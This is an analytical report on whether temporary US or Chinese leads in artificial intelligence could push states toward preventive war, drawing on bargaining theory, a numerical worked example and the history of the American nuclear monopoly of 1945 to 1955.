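# Temporary Leads in Artificial Intelligence and the Race Between States to Use Them

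## What counts as a lead, a window and a race

A temporary lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period in which one country has better AI systems than its rivals and expects them to catch up. Strategists worry about such periods because a government that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to use it early, and its weaker rivals have a reason to stop it before it does. Most of this reasoning comes from earlier work on armies, navies and nuclear weapons, as do the terms "lead", "window" and "race", which different writers use in different senses.

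Nearly all of the debate is about the United States and China, and in practice the models of a few companies stand for each country. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the American firms that hold the edge. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. "America leads" therefore usually means that a model from one of the American firms does better than any model from a Chinese firm. It does not mean that the American government owns that model or has used it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her paper for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that commercial developers often have their own timelines and incentives, which can diverge from those of their governments.

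Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, was near the frontier when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but newer models surpassed it long ago. Frontier models can work with images, audio, video and computer code as well as language, according to CISAC's *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that could do the work of an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer would come much closer. Writers differ on what counts as AGI. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection define the term, and found that most of the definitions combined human-level performance, a general range of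 tasks and some degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains.

### Four things called "the AI lead"

"Lead" most often means the gap between the two sides' best *released* models, those that customers or researchers can use. Outsiders can run the same tests on both sides' models, so they can express the gap in months. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that reaches a certain score on a programming test, and no Chinese model reaches that score until August. The Chinese lag on that test is seven months. A different test might give a lag of four months or twelve.

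The figure measures how old a level of performance was when the follower reached it, not how soon the follower will draw level with the leader. If Chinese companies always needed seven months to match the newest American model, the United States would have each capability to itself for only seven months but would stay ahead indefinitely. A "short" lead can therefore mean a narrow one or one that will soon end.

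Companies also hold models that nobody outside can test. A developer might finish a model in March, use it internally to write software, and put it on sale in September; a comparison made in August would miss it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that companies had sometimes held models back for many months two years earlier, but now reported outside testing periods of days to weeks. The gap between the best unreleased American and Chinese models is wider than the public gap if American firms hold models back for longer, and narrower if Chinese firms do. A government has few ways to find out which is the case. Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear forces, since an adversary can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

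The third meaning concerns *compute*, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, which comes from advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Kahl and Mitre attribute the American edge partly to US controls on exports of these chips to China. Compute matters even when both countries have equally good models. If a developer publishes the trained parameters of a strong model, making it an open-weight model, both countries can run and modify it. But a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies, and so put ten times as much machine labour into designing weapons or finding flaws in software. Brundage expects computing power for adapting and running AI systems to be the main limit on states that trail the United States.

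Finally, a state can lead in *use*, which is how far its economy and armed forces have put AI to work. A country might own the world's best model while its factories, ministries and air bases hardly use it. Kahl and Mitre describe a similar risk for the United States. They write that the Pentagon buys slowly and has a culture that resists change, and that national security agencies do not get early access to the newest models, while the Chinese state requires civilian firms and the military to share technology.

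Their July 2025 account shows how a country can be ahead in one sense and behind in another. They judged the United States to be narrowly ahead in developing AGI, with Chinese models only months behind, but they judged China to be the world leader in installing industrial robots. Robot installations are an imperfect measure of AI use, since many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI. An official who considers only one of these comparisons will conclude either that the United States has time to spare or that it is already late.

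Kahl and Mitre, writing for RAND, an American research organisation, do not think that a single ranking can capture all this. They count at least five distinct races between the two countries:

- the race to innovate, which is the race for AGI;
- the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- the race to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption it causes;
- the race to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and technical standards;
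- the "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut corners on safety, and which both countries should want to avoid.

The first of these includes the released models, the unreleased models and much of the compute, and the next two are both parts of what this report calls use. The fourth adds the question of whose technology other countries depend on, which none of the four meanings covers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) keeps the list and argues that a country could lose the initial race to develop advanced AI and still come out ahead, if it suffered less damage from accidents and misuse while putting the technology to use.

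### Windows, and two kinds of attack

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state holds an advantage that it expects to lose. A window of vulnerability is the same period seen from the weaker side. If country A has an AI system that can break into most computer networks, and both governments expect country B to have an equivalent in nine months, then for those nine months A has a window of opportunity and B has a window of vulnerability. The window exists even if A never loses its general lead, because A still expects to lose this particular advantage, though B's next system may again arrive nine months after A's.

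The term "window" belongs to theory about the causes of war. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for his course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Van Evera states the central hypothesis that war becomes more likely as the balance of power between states swings more widely. He says a window can open when one state builds up its forces or economy faster than the other, or when alliances shift. In AI, the first could happen if a company trains a much stronger model, and the second if a country that makes advanced chips stops selling them to one side.

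In this theory, a government's decisions depend largely on what it expects, so it can act on a window that does not exist. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russian industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, and this belief helped push them towards war. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, notes that they had overestimated the growth.

A state in slow decline may also have a short chance to stop it. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that preventive war becomes more tempting when a declining state believes it has such a chance, and thinks that Vladimir Putin probably saw one before Ukraine could join NATO. In AI, a state that has been falling behind for years might see its one chance to act in the months before its rival switches on a very large data centre.

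How such a state might then act depends on what it fears. A state launches a *preemptive* attack when it believes a rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state launches a *preventive* attack to stop a rival from growing stronger later, a motive RAND describes as "the desire to fight sooner rather than later". Examples are Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although the American government called the invasion preemptive at the time.

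A government considering preemption must judge whether an enemy that can already attack is about to do so, while one considering prevention must forecast what the enemy will be able to do years from now, which is a much less reliable judgement. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones. The distinction can still be unclear. At Osirak, the threat was years away, but the Israeli government thought its chance to remove it was about to pass.

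Suppose that a state sabotages a rival's data centre. The attack is preventive if the state expects the AI trained there to make the rival dominant two years later, and preemptive if it believes the rival will use the AI there to cripple the state's air defences that same night. RAND distinguishes both from opportunistic aggression, in which a state attacks simply because its target is weak at the moment. That category matters for AI because a state with a short-lived lead might use it out of fear of what comes afterwards or because it can now take something it wants, and an observer could find it hard to tell which.

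### A race to be first and an arms race

A race usually has a finish line, and American policy often treats AI as if it had one too. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, compares the AI contest to the space race. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the AI race when he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as Kahl and Mitre recount in *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. On this view, the goal is usually to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

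In an arms race, by contrast, each side builds because the other has built. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Kreps explains that states that cannot tell whether a rival's new forces are meant for defence or attack assume the worst and expand their own, and the rival then does the same. Soviet and American missile stockpiles grew in roughly this way during the Cold War, and no warhead count would have ended that contest the way the first Moon landing ended the race to the Moon. In Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, a critique of the race metaphor argues that AI has no such endpoint either.

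The same lead can matter more in a race to be first than in an arms race. In a race to be first, arriving a month late may be as bad as never arriving if the winner can keep the others out, whereas a state that is a month late in an arms race is weaker for a month. Van Evera observes that arms races also create windows, because a side that finishes a round of building has an advantage until the other side finishes its response.

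AI competition has features of both. Orders for chips and data centres can look like two states responding to each other's stockpiles, while AGI is talked about as a finish line. People disagree about whether that line exists. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no clear end point and no medal for coming first, and thinks both countries should focus as much on spreading AI through society as on building better models. Jackson takes a middle position. Borrowing an image from the scholar Jeffrey Ding, he describes a sprint to some very advanced AI followed by a marathon of putting it to use.

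### Two claims that assume opposite things

Writers on AI and war often treat two claims as one. The first is that the lead is short, so the leader will hurry. If Chinese companies will match an American system within months, the American government must get what it wants from being ahead, such as a favourable settlement of a territorial dispute, before then.

The second is that the lead will soon be permanent, so the rival will hurry. In this scenario, the leader's AI systems begin to do the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the leader advances too fast for anyone to catch up. The leader then gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means it is strong enough to dominate all other actors, whatever they do. A rival that expects this has to act before it happens, because afterwards it will be too late.

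Under both claims, the side whose position is getting worse prefers to act now. That side is the leader in the first claim and the follower in the second. In each case, the other side has a reason to wait. A follower that expects to catch up in a few months has little to gain from a dangerous attack in the meantime, and a leader that expects its advantage to grow can be patient. Using both claims to show that everyone must hurry means assuming that the same lead is both shrinking and growing.

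Both claims can be held without contradiction, but only with an extra premise. The two governments may have different expectations. If Washington expects Chinese firms to catch up while Beijing expects American firms to pull away, both would hurry, and one of them would be mistaken. Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's 2006 study, stresses in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that such beliefs can drive preventive action even where the feared capability is technically out of reach. Or there may be a threshold below which leads close quickly and above which they widen, giving both sides reason to rush towards it. This explanation requires a finish line, which Wang and others doubt exists. The claims may also refer to different leads. The gap between released models could close while the gap in compute grows, and a forecast about "the lead" would then depend on which gap gives one state power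 over another.

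## Why a state might act before its advantage fades

Expecting to grow weaker is not by itself a reason to fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide what they are disputing without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), criticized arguments about preventive war for typically overlooking this possibility. They explain why a declining state fears the future, but not why the rising state doesn't offer enough concessions to prevent an attack, which it has strong reason to avoid while it is still weak.

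His explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. It can hand over something valuable today and promise to be just as generous next year, but by then it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The declining state knows this, so it does not trust the promise.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may fear its rival even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, he writes, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to press Washington hard. The United States fought the war for Kuwait to prevent that. Austria worried in 1914 that a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans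 and unsettle the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but the promise would have been worthless. A weaker Austria would have had to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, and that would have tempted Russia to adopt one, whatever it had originally intended.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by force. A rising state can compensate its rival only with what it has at the time. It can offset the rival's slow decline through a series of concessions, but a sudden decline may require more than it can concede at once. Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage,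 a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which is also a sudden shift in power.

Theories of windows and decline address when the danger of preventive war arises. Fearon credits Stephen Van Evera as the only scholar he knew to have analysed at length the role of credible promises in preventive war. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers start major wars when they are militarily strong but expect a deep and inevitable decline, and that a declining state is freer to attack when it has only one other great power to beat. Losing a lead in AI models falls far short of deep decline, unless those models determine the overall balance of power.

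### A worked example

Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a strait. Both value future gains less than present ones, so a gain of 1 next year is worth δ = 0.9 today, a gain of 1 the year after is worth 0.81, and so on. Holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A war permanently settles who holds the prize and does one-time damage c to each side. The leading state would win a war now with probability p = 0.7. Its rival will have overtaken it by next year, and from then on the leading state's probability of winning would be q = 0.4.

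If the leading state fights now, it can expect

p/(1 − δ) − c = 7 − c.

If it waits, the most that the rival can give it this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year the rival is stronger and offers only just enough to stop the state from fighting. That amount is what a war would be worth to the state at that point, q/(1 − δ) − c = 4 − c. Discounted by one year, this makes waiting worth at most

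1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) − c] = 1 + 0.9(4 − c).

The state therefore fights if p/(1 − δ) − c is greater than 1 + δq/(1 − δ) − δc. Collecting the probabilities on the left and the costs on the right gives

(p − δq)/(1 − δ) > 1 + c(1 − δ).

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rearranged. With the numbers above, the left side is (0.7 − 0.36)/0.1 = 3.4. If war costs 2, the right side is 1.2, so the state fights even though its rival has offered it everything for a year.

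The inequality holds only if the state would still gain from a war next year, which here means a cost of 4 or less. At a higher cost, the state can no longer threaten war next year, so the rival can keep the whole prize from then on. But the rival cannot push the state's share below zero, so waiting is still worth 1. Fighting now is worth 7 − c, so the state fights if the cost is below 6. Applying the inequality beyond its range would wrongly put the limit at 24.

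| Cost of war to each side (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.8 | fights |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | fights |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | has no preference |
| 30 | −23 | 1 | waits |

The war in the top row leaves both sides worse off than a treaty could. A treaty that gave the leading state 0.7 of the prize every year would be worth 7 to it and 3 to its rival, whereas war is worth 5 and 1. But nobody can enforce the treaty, so the rival could cut the state's share to 0.2 the next year, and the state would accept because fighting would bring it no more than that.

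If the state's odds fell more slowly, from 0.7 to 0.4 over ten years (0.03 a year), the rival could prevent a war costing 2 by conceding 0.77 of the prize in the first year and gradually less after that. If the odds never fell, the left side of the inequality would be 0.7, while the right side is never less than 1, so the state would not fight however low the cost of war. An American lead that stayed at seven months might be an example, since America's odds in a conflict could then stay constant.

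Whether a state acts early also depends heavily on how much damage a war would do. Between two states with nuclear weapons, that damage may be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

### What the example takes for granted

In the example, the rival drives the hardest possible bargain next year and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Under Powell's stricter test, the declining state must prefer war even if the rival would keep only what it could win by force. If war costs 2, the rival could expect 6 − 2 = 4 from fighting next year, which would leave 6 for the declining state. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, more than the 5 it can expect from war now, so the state would wait. On these terms it fights only if war costs less than about 1.3. For costs between 1.3 and 6, whether the two states fight depends on how they expect to share the savings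 from peace, which a government can only guess in advance.

The example also assumes that victory is permanent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. A defeated rival can rebuild, and its promises are no more enforceable than before. If victory secured the prize for only three years, the leading state would expect to gain 0.7 × 2.71, or about 1.9, from a war that costs 2. It would do better to accept the rival's offer.

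The argument also assumes that both governments know the odds and agree on them. Fearon treats disagreement about strength or resolve as a separate cause of war, and he does not think fear of decline alone produced the war of 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Fearon argues only that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war, not that it made them choose war.

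In a simple model of this choice, each state is a single decision-maker that can only fight or wait. Real governments have options short of war, and private companies develop most AI.

### When the rival chooses to grow stronger

The odds in the example fall on their own, as they might if the rival's economy grew faster. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a state decides to build up its forces. A state can be deterred from doing so. They conclude that if everyone can see what the rival is building, peace prevails, because the rival knows that a dangerous programme would bring on an attack. Preventive war over such a programme requires uncertainty about whether it exists.

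The same numbers, with the cost of war again at 2, illustrate why a state might attack over a weapons programme that it only suspects. Suppose that the leading state's odds of winning stay at 0.7 unless the rival builds a new weapon, which would reduce them to 0.4 next year. If the rival builds nothing, it can keep half of the prize every year, worth 5 in total. If it builds openly, the leading state attacks before the weapon is ready, and the rival can expect only 3 − 2 = 1, so it does not build openly. But a secret programme that succeeded would be worth 7.7 to the rival, even if the leading state conceded nothing more this year. The leading state can work this out too. Once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 19 per cent, it does better to attack than to wait, even if the rival would give it the whole prize for a year. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that states may strike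 without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

AI meets the uncertainty condition more easily than most military technology because rivals cannot count it the way they count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that tests of AI systems' capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government might know how many data centres its rival has but not whether the models trained there could disable the government's own air defences.

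The deterrence half of the argument fits AI less well. It assumes that a government weighs the military gain from a programme against the risk of an attack, and can stop the programme if the risk is too high. But companies build frontier models mainly to sell them. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to restrain an industry on which much of its economy may depend, and prove it had done so. Both countries could therefore face large shifts in power that neither government chose for military reasons, which would be closer to the shifts caused by economic growth in the older theory.

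### The AI argument in five premises

Some writers apply this theory to AI directly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. For the leading state, the argument that it should act before its advantage fades needs five premises:

1. The lead is usable: better AI gives a state power over its rival.
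2. The lead will fade.
3. The leader's government knows that it will fade.
4. Acting now brings gains that outlast the lead.
5. No bargain with the rival would do as well.

In the worked example, the 0.7 represents usability and the drop to 0.4 represents fading. Lasting gains correspond to a war that settles the matter permanently, and the lack of a good bargain is the commitment problem.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects emphatic statements from people who expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed" within years. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a state with a monopoly on superintelligence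 to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire. Both statements are about superintelligence, so neither shows that a lead of a few months in today's commercial models gives a government anything it could use against a nuclear power.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the United States and its allies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* appeared just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to American ones in some respects. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could obtain that many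 chips, both countries would have such systems. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time.

Amodei hedged this more than people who repeat the phrase tend to. He called it unclear whether the United States would remain the only country with the technology, and wrote of "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. In a note he added that the aim was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. He also gave a reason to think that merely losing the lead would leave the United States worse off than China. With equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base. In the example's terms, he thinks America's odds might fall below one half even if the two countries had equally good models.

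Amodei's sentence suggests that a temporary lead might become permanent if the leader uses it well, which would give the leader a strong reason to hurry. But the mechanism he names, AI that improves AI, may not require the leader to do anything to its rival. If it works by itself, the leader can continue its research and let the gap widen. The leader would then have reason to act against the rival only if the rival could catch up before the process took hold. Aschenbrenner thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in such a process, which makes timing important but does not explain why the leader would need force. Anthropic went further in a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

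Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If so, leads would fade, but they would also be less likely to bring lasting gains, since a rival that can steal one breakthrough may be able to steal the next. To make a lasting gain, a leader would have to use its advantage to take something that a rival could not recover through espionage, such as territory.

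The premise about what leaders know has less evidence behind it. American officials plainly believe that the stakes are high. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet in another statement that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says that the United States leads China and all others "and will continue to do so". If he believes this, he does not fear losing the lead. The remark is weak evidence of what he expects, because politicians have reasons to sound confident in public, but it does not support the view that American leaders expect their lead to run out. Researchers on earlier wars also have difficulty establishing what leaders expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment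 Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test of the theory needs a measure of expected shifts in power, and that records of how power actually changed cannot take its place.

The theory's most precise objections are to the premise that no bargain would do as well. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model with full information, that power shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over the *sources* of their power. States have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes for this reason. A rising AI power could similarly agree to limit its purchases of chips, or to build some of its data centres where others could inspect them. An agreement would probably have to be based on hardware, because chips can be counted, whereas a state that hands over a trained model's file may have kept a copy.

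Whether a state acts early also depends on how smoothly AI turns into power. Powell describes an earlier result by Fearon about states bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight, because one side can make a series of demands that each leave the other no better off fighting than giving way. If the odds jump at some point, as they might when a mountain pass changes hands, sufficiently patient states can end up at war. Gradual improvement in AI would resemble the first case, but a threshold beyond which one country's systems began to improve themselves rapidly would resemble the mountain pass, and the last concession before it would be very hard to make.

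Aschenbrenner expects a bargain once it is clear that the United States will win. He would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for an agreement to stop the spread of the technology. Because the United States is the state growing stronger in this case, China would face the commitment problem. It would have to trust the United States to keep the promise even after the United States had gained the power to break it.

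### Ways of acting short of war

Most of those who want the United States to use its lead propose steps short of war. The leader might coerce its rival, rush to deploy its own systems, or tighten limits on what the rival can buy. Each option has its own drawbacks, some longer-lasting than others.

A state uses coercion to try to win a concession without a fight. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with superintelligence could force all other AI programmes to stop, by threats or by military action. A rival could break a coerced promise once it recovered its strength, so the leader would want a concession that is hard to reverse, such as the dismantling of data centres. But a rival has the most reason to refuse that kind of concession, because making it invites further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that the Soviet Union seems to have wanted for the defence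 of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon explains that the Finns refused because they did not trust Stalin to stop at the islands.

A leader might also deploy an AI system before it is ready. An analysis from the Lowy Institute describes pressure to launch "an unfinished, unsafe AGI system" to keep the rival from deploying first. It uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which both governments know the danger but fear each other more, and it concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. That conclusion depends on how a government ranks the outcomes. A catastrophe that strikes everyone would harm the leader too, so in the worked example it would be part of what the leader stands to lose by acting. Accepting a high chance of it makes sense only for a government that regards coming second as about equally bad.

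Export limits aim to slow the leading state's decline. Amodei argues that only well-enforced controls on chip sales can keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need. If such controls held the leading state's odds at 0.65 next year instead of letting them fall to 0.4, a war that cost 2 would no longer be worth fighting. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, finds that when states are unsure of each other's intentions, limited containment makes a rising state's friendly gestures more believable, because a hostile state has less to gain from faking them. These gestures can dissuade the declining state from war even during a large shift in power. The study finds that preventive war remains rational only where the declining state already knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. But chip controls also take away some of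 the growth the rival was counting on, and a rival that expects them to tighten further has its own reason to act early.

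## What states did with earlier temporary advantages

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too, and relations between the two countries were getting worse. Yet the United States neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum, which is evidence against the idea that a fading lead pushes governments to act early. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 did go to war when their leaders thought their position would weaken with time, although historians disagree about how much that belief mattered. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would gain a temporary lead in long-range missiles, but it did not.

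### The American nuclear monopoly

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs.

| Date | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 | none |
| July 1946 | 9 | none |
| July 1947 | 13 | none |
| July 1948 | 50 | none |
| 1949 | about 170 | first test in August |
| 1950 | 250 to 300 | a handful |
| Mid-1953 | about 1,000 | about 50 a year earlier |
| 1955 | about 2,000 | 190 to 426 |

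Most of these figures come from RAND, which draws on the historian David Alan Rosenberg. The number for 1949 comes from an official count that the American government released decades later. In December 1946 the United States also had only 30 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, and they could have reached many Soviet targets only by flying one way. Planners had little information beyond prewar maps and what the Germans had learned during the war. President Truman had no formal briefing on the stockpile until April 1947, and its small size shocked him.

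The government also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. The official *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, estimates from both 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953, so the forecast did not change as the test approached. *JOE-1* (2009), an account of how the United States detected the test, explains that analysts erred partly because they did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Soviet government had hoped to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own programme, and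 Truman's announcement in September probably stunned Stalin.

### Who wanted to use the monopoly

Calls for preventive war began almost as soon as the Second World War ended. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the New York Times that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. A few months later he wrote to Congress that without an enforceable world agreement, the United States and its allies "must have an exclusive supremacy in the field". General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, said that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In June 1948 the staff and students of the Air War College concluded that military action before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons appeared to be "the only ultimate means of attaining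 security for our nation and the world".

Some civilians preferred an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, among others, wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly to force Moscow to moderate its behaviour and accept international control. Supporters often added that if the threat led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. RAND counts Winston Churchill, then out of office, among a more hawkish group that favoured preventive war itself.

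Advocates of preventive war against the Soviet Union were never more than a small minority, and some stood to gain from it, since a strategy of striking first from the air would have shifted money from the army and navy to the air force. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima, called the idea "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans "terribly miscast" as conquerors. RAND finds no evidence for some historians' claim that senior officials urged Truman to start a preventive war during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49.

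### Why the government refused

The most obvious explanation is that the attack would not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of army, navy and air force officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not bring about a surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced quickly into Western Europe, and most Soviet citizens would probably have rallied behind their government. A separate study in January 1950 estimated that 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers would reach their targets and only 50 to 70 per cent would return.

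The weakness of the American atomic force cannot fully explain why the United States did not wage preventive war on the Soviet Union, because the size of the stockpile was secret. Most opponents of such a war did not know how weak the force was, while the air force generals who wanted to use it did. The opponents argued that a surprise attack would be immoral and foreign to American tradition, that allies would object, and that nobody could say what the United States would do with a defeated Soviet Union. RAND considers the moral objection the main obstacle, but its evidence is mostly what officials said and wrote, and officials may be more willing to call a war immoral than to admit that they cannot win it.

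The years after 1949 help separate the two explanations, because American forces then grew very quickly while the Soviet Union was still far behind. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), Marc Trachtenberg argued that concern about this shifting balance influenced American policy throughout the period up to 1954, even though no president chose war. In the first months of the Korean War, American leaders feared a general war for which they were not ready. As rearmament took effect, they became more willing to run risks.

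The government had formally considered preventive war in April 1950, in NSC-68, a policy paper for the president's National Security Council. NSC-68 listed war as one of four courses of action and rejected it. It argued that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviets could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many people at home and abroad would also doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. NSC-68 accepted that the United States should strike first, if it could, when an attack was imminent. It also stated that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement.

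NSC-68 recommended using the advantage in another way, as time for the United States and its allies to rearm. It predicted that American superiority would deter Soviet aggression for the time being, but warned that without rearmament, the Soviet Union's growing arsenal might put the allies in a disastrous position in about 1954. Rearming would postpone that date. Besides fighting or simply waiting, a government that believes its lead is temporary can therefore use the time to prepare for losing it.

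The Korean War, which began two months later, revived calls for preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that the United States should "become the first aggressor for peace". Truman reprimanded him. The air force removed General Orvil Anderson, the commander of the Air University, from his post after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Yet Truman's diary shows that he considered sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum to end the war.

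Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war more seriously. After the Soviet Union tested a far more powerful bomb in August 1953, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms competition went on indefinitely, the cost might drive the country to war or dictatorship. The government might then have to ask whether its duty to future generations was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate". In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, called the idea abhorrent. In January 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy that rejected preventive war outright.

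By then the United States had well over a thousand bombs, but victory was still doubtful. An official study in February 1955 estimated that an American attack would kill 60 million people and still might not destroy the Soviet atomic force. Eisenhower also doubted that anyone could occupy the Soviet Union afterwards. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 75 per cent of respondents rejected going to war while the United States was still ahead, and less than 14 per cent supported it. Greater American strength therefore did not remove the practical objections, and the record does not show what a president would have done with a force that could win easily.

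### What the monopoly was worth

The United States may have benefited from its atomic monopoly in peacetime, even if it never used it in war. The monopoly allowed the country to send most of its soldiers home while still protecting Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger. Before the first Soviet atomic test, the Western powers founded NATO and prepared to set up a West German state, which Moscow strongly opposed. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the planes supplying the city.

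The monopoly also failed to prevent many things. Before it had a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded Berlin. China also had no bomb when it attacked American troops in Korea in late 1950.

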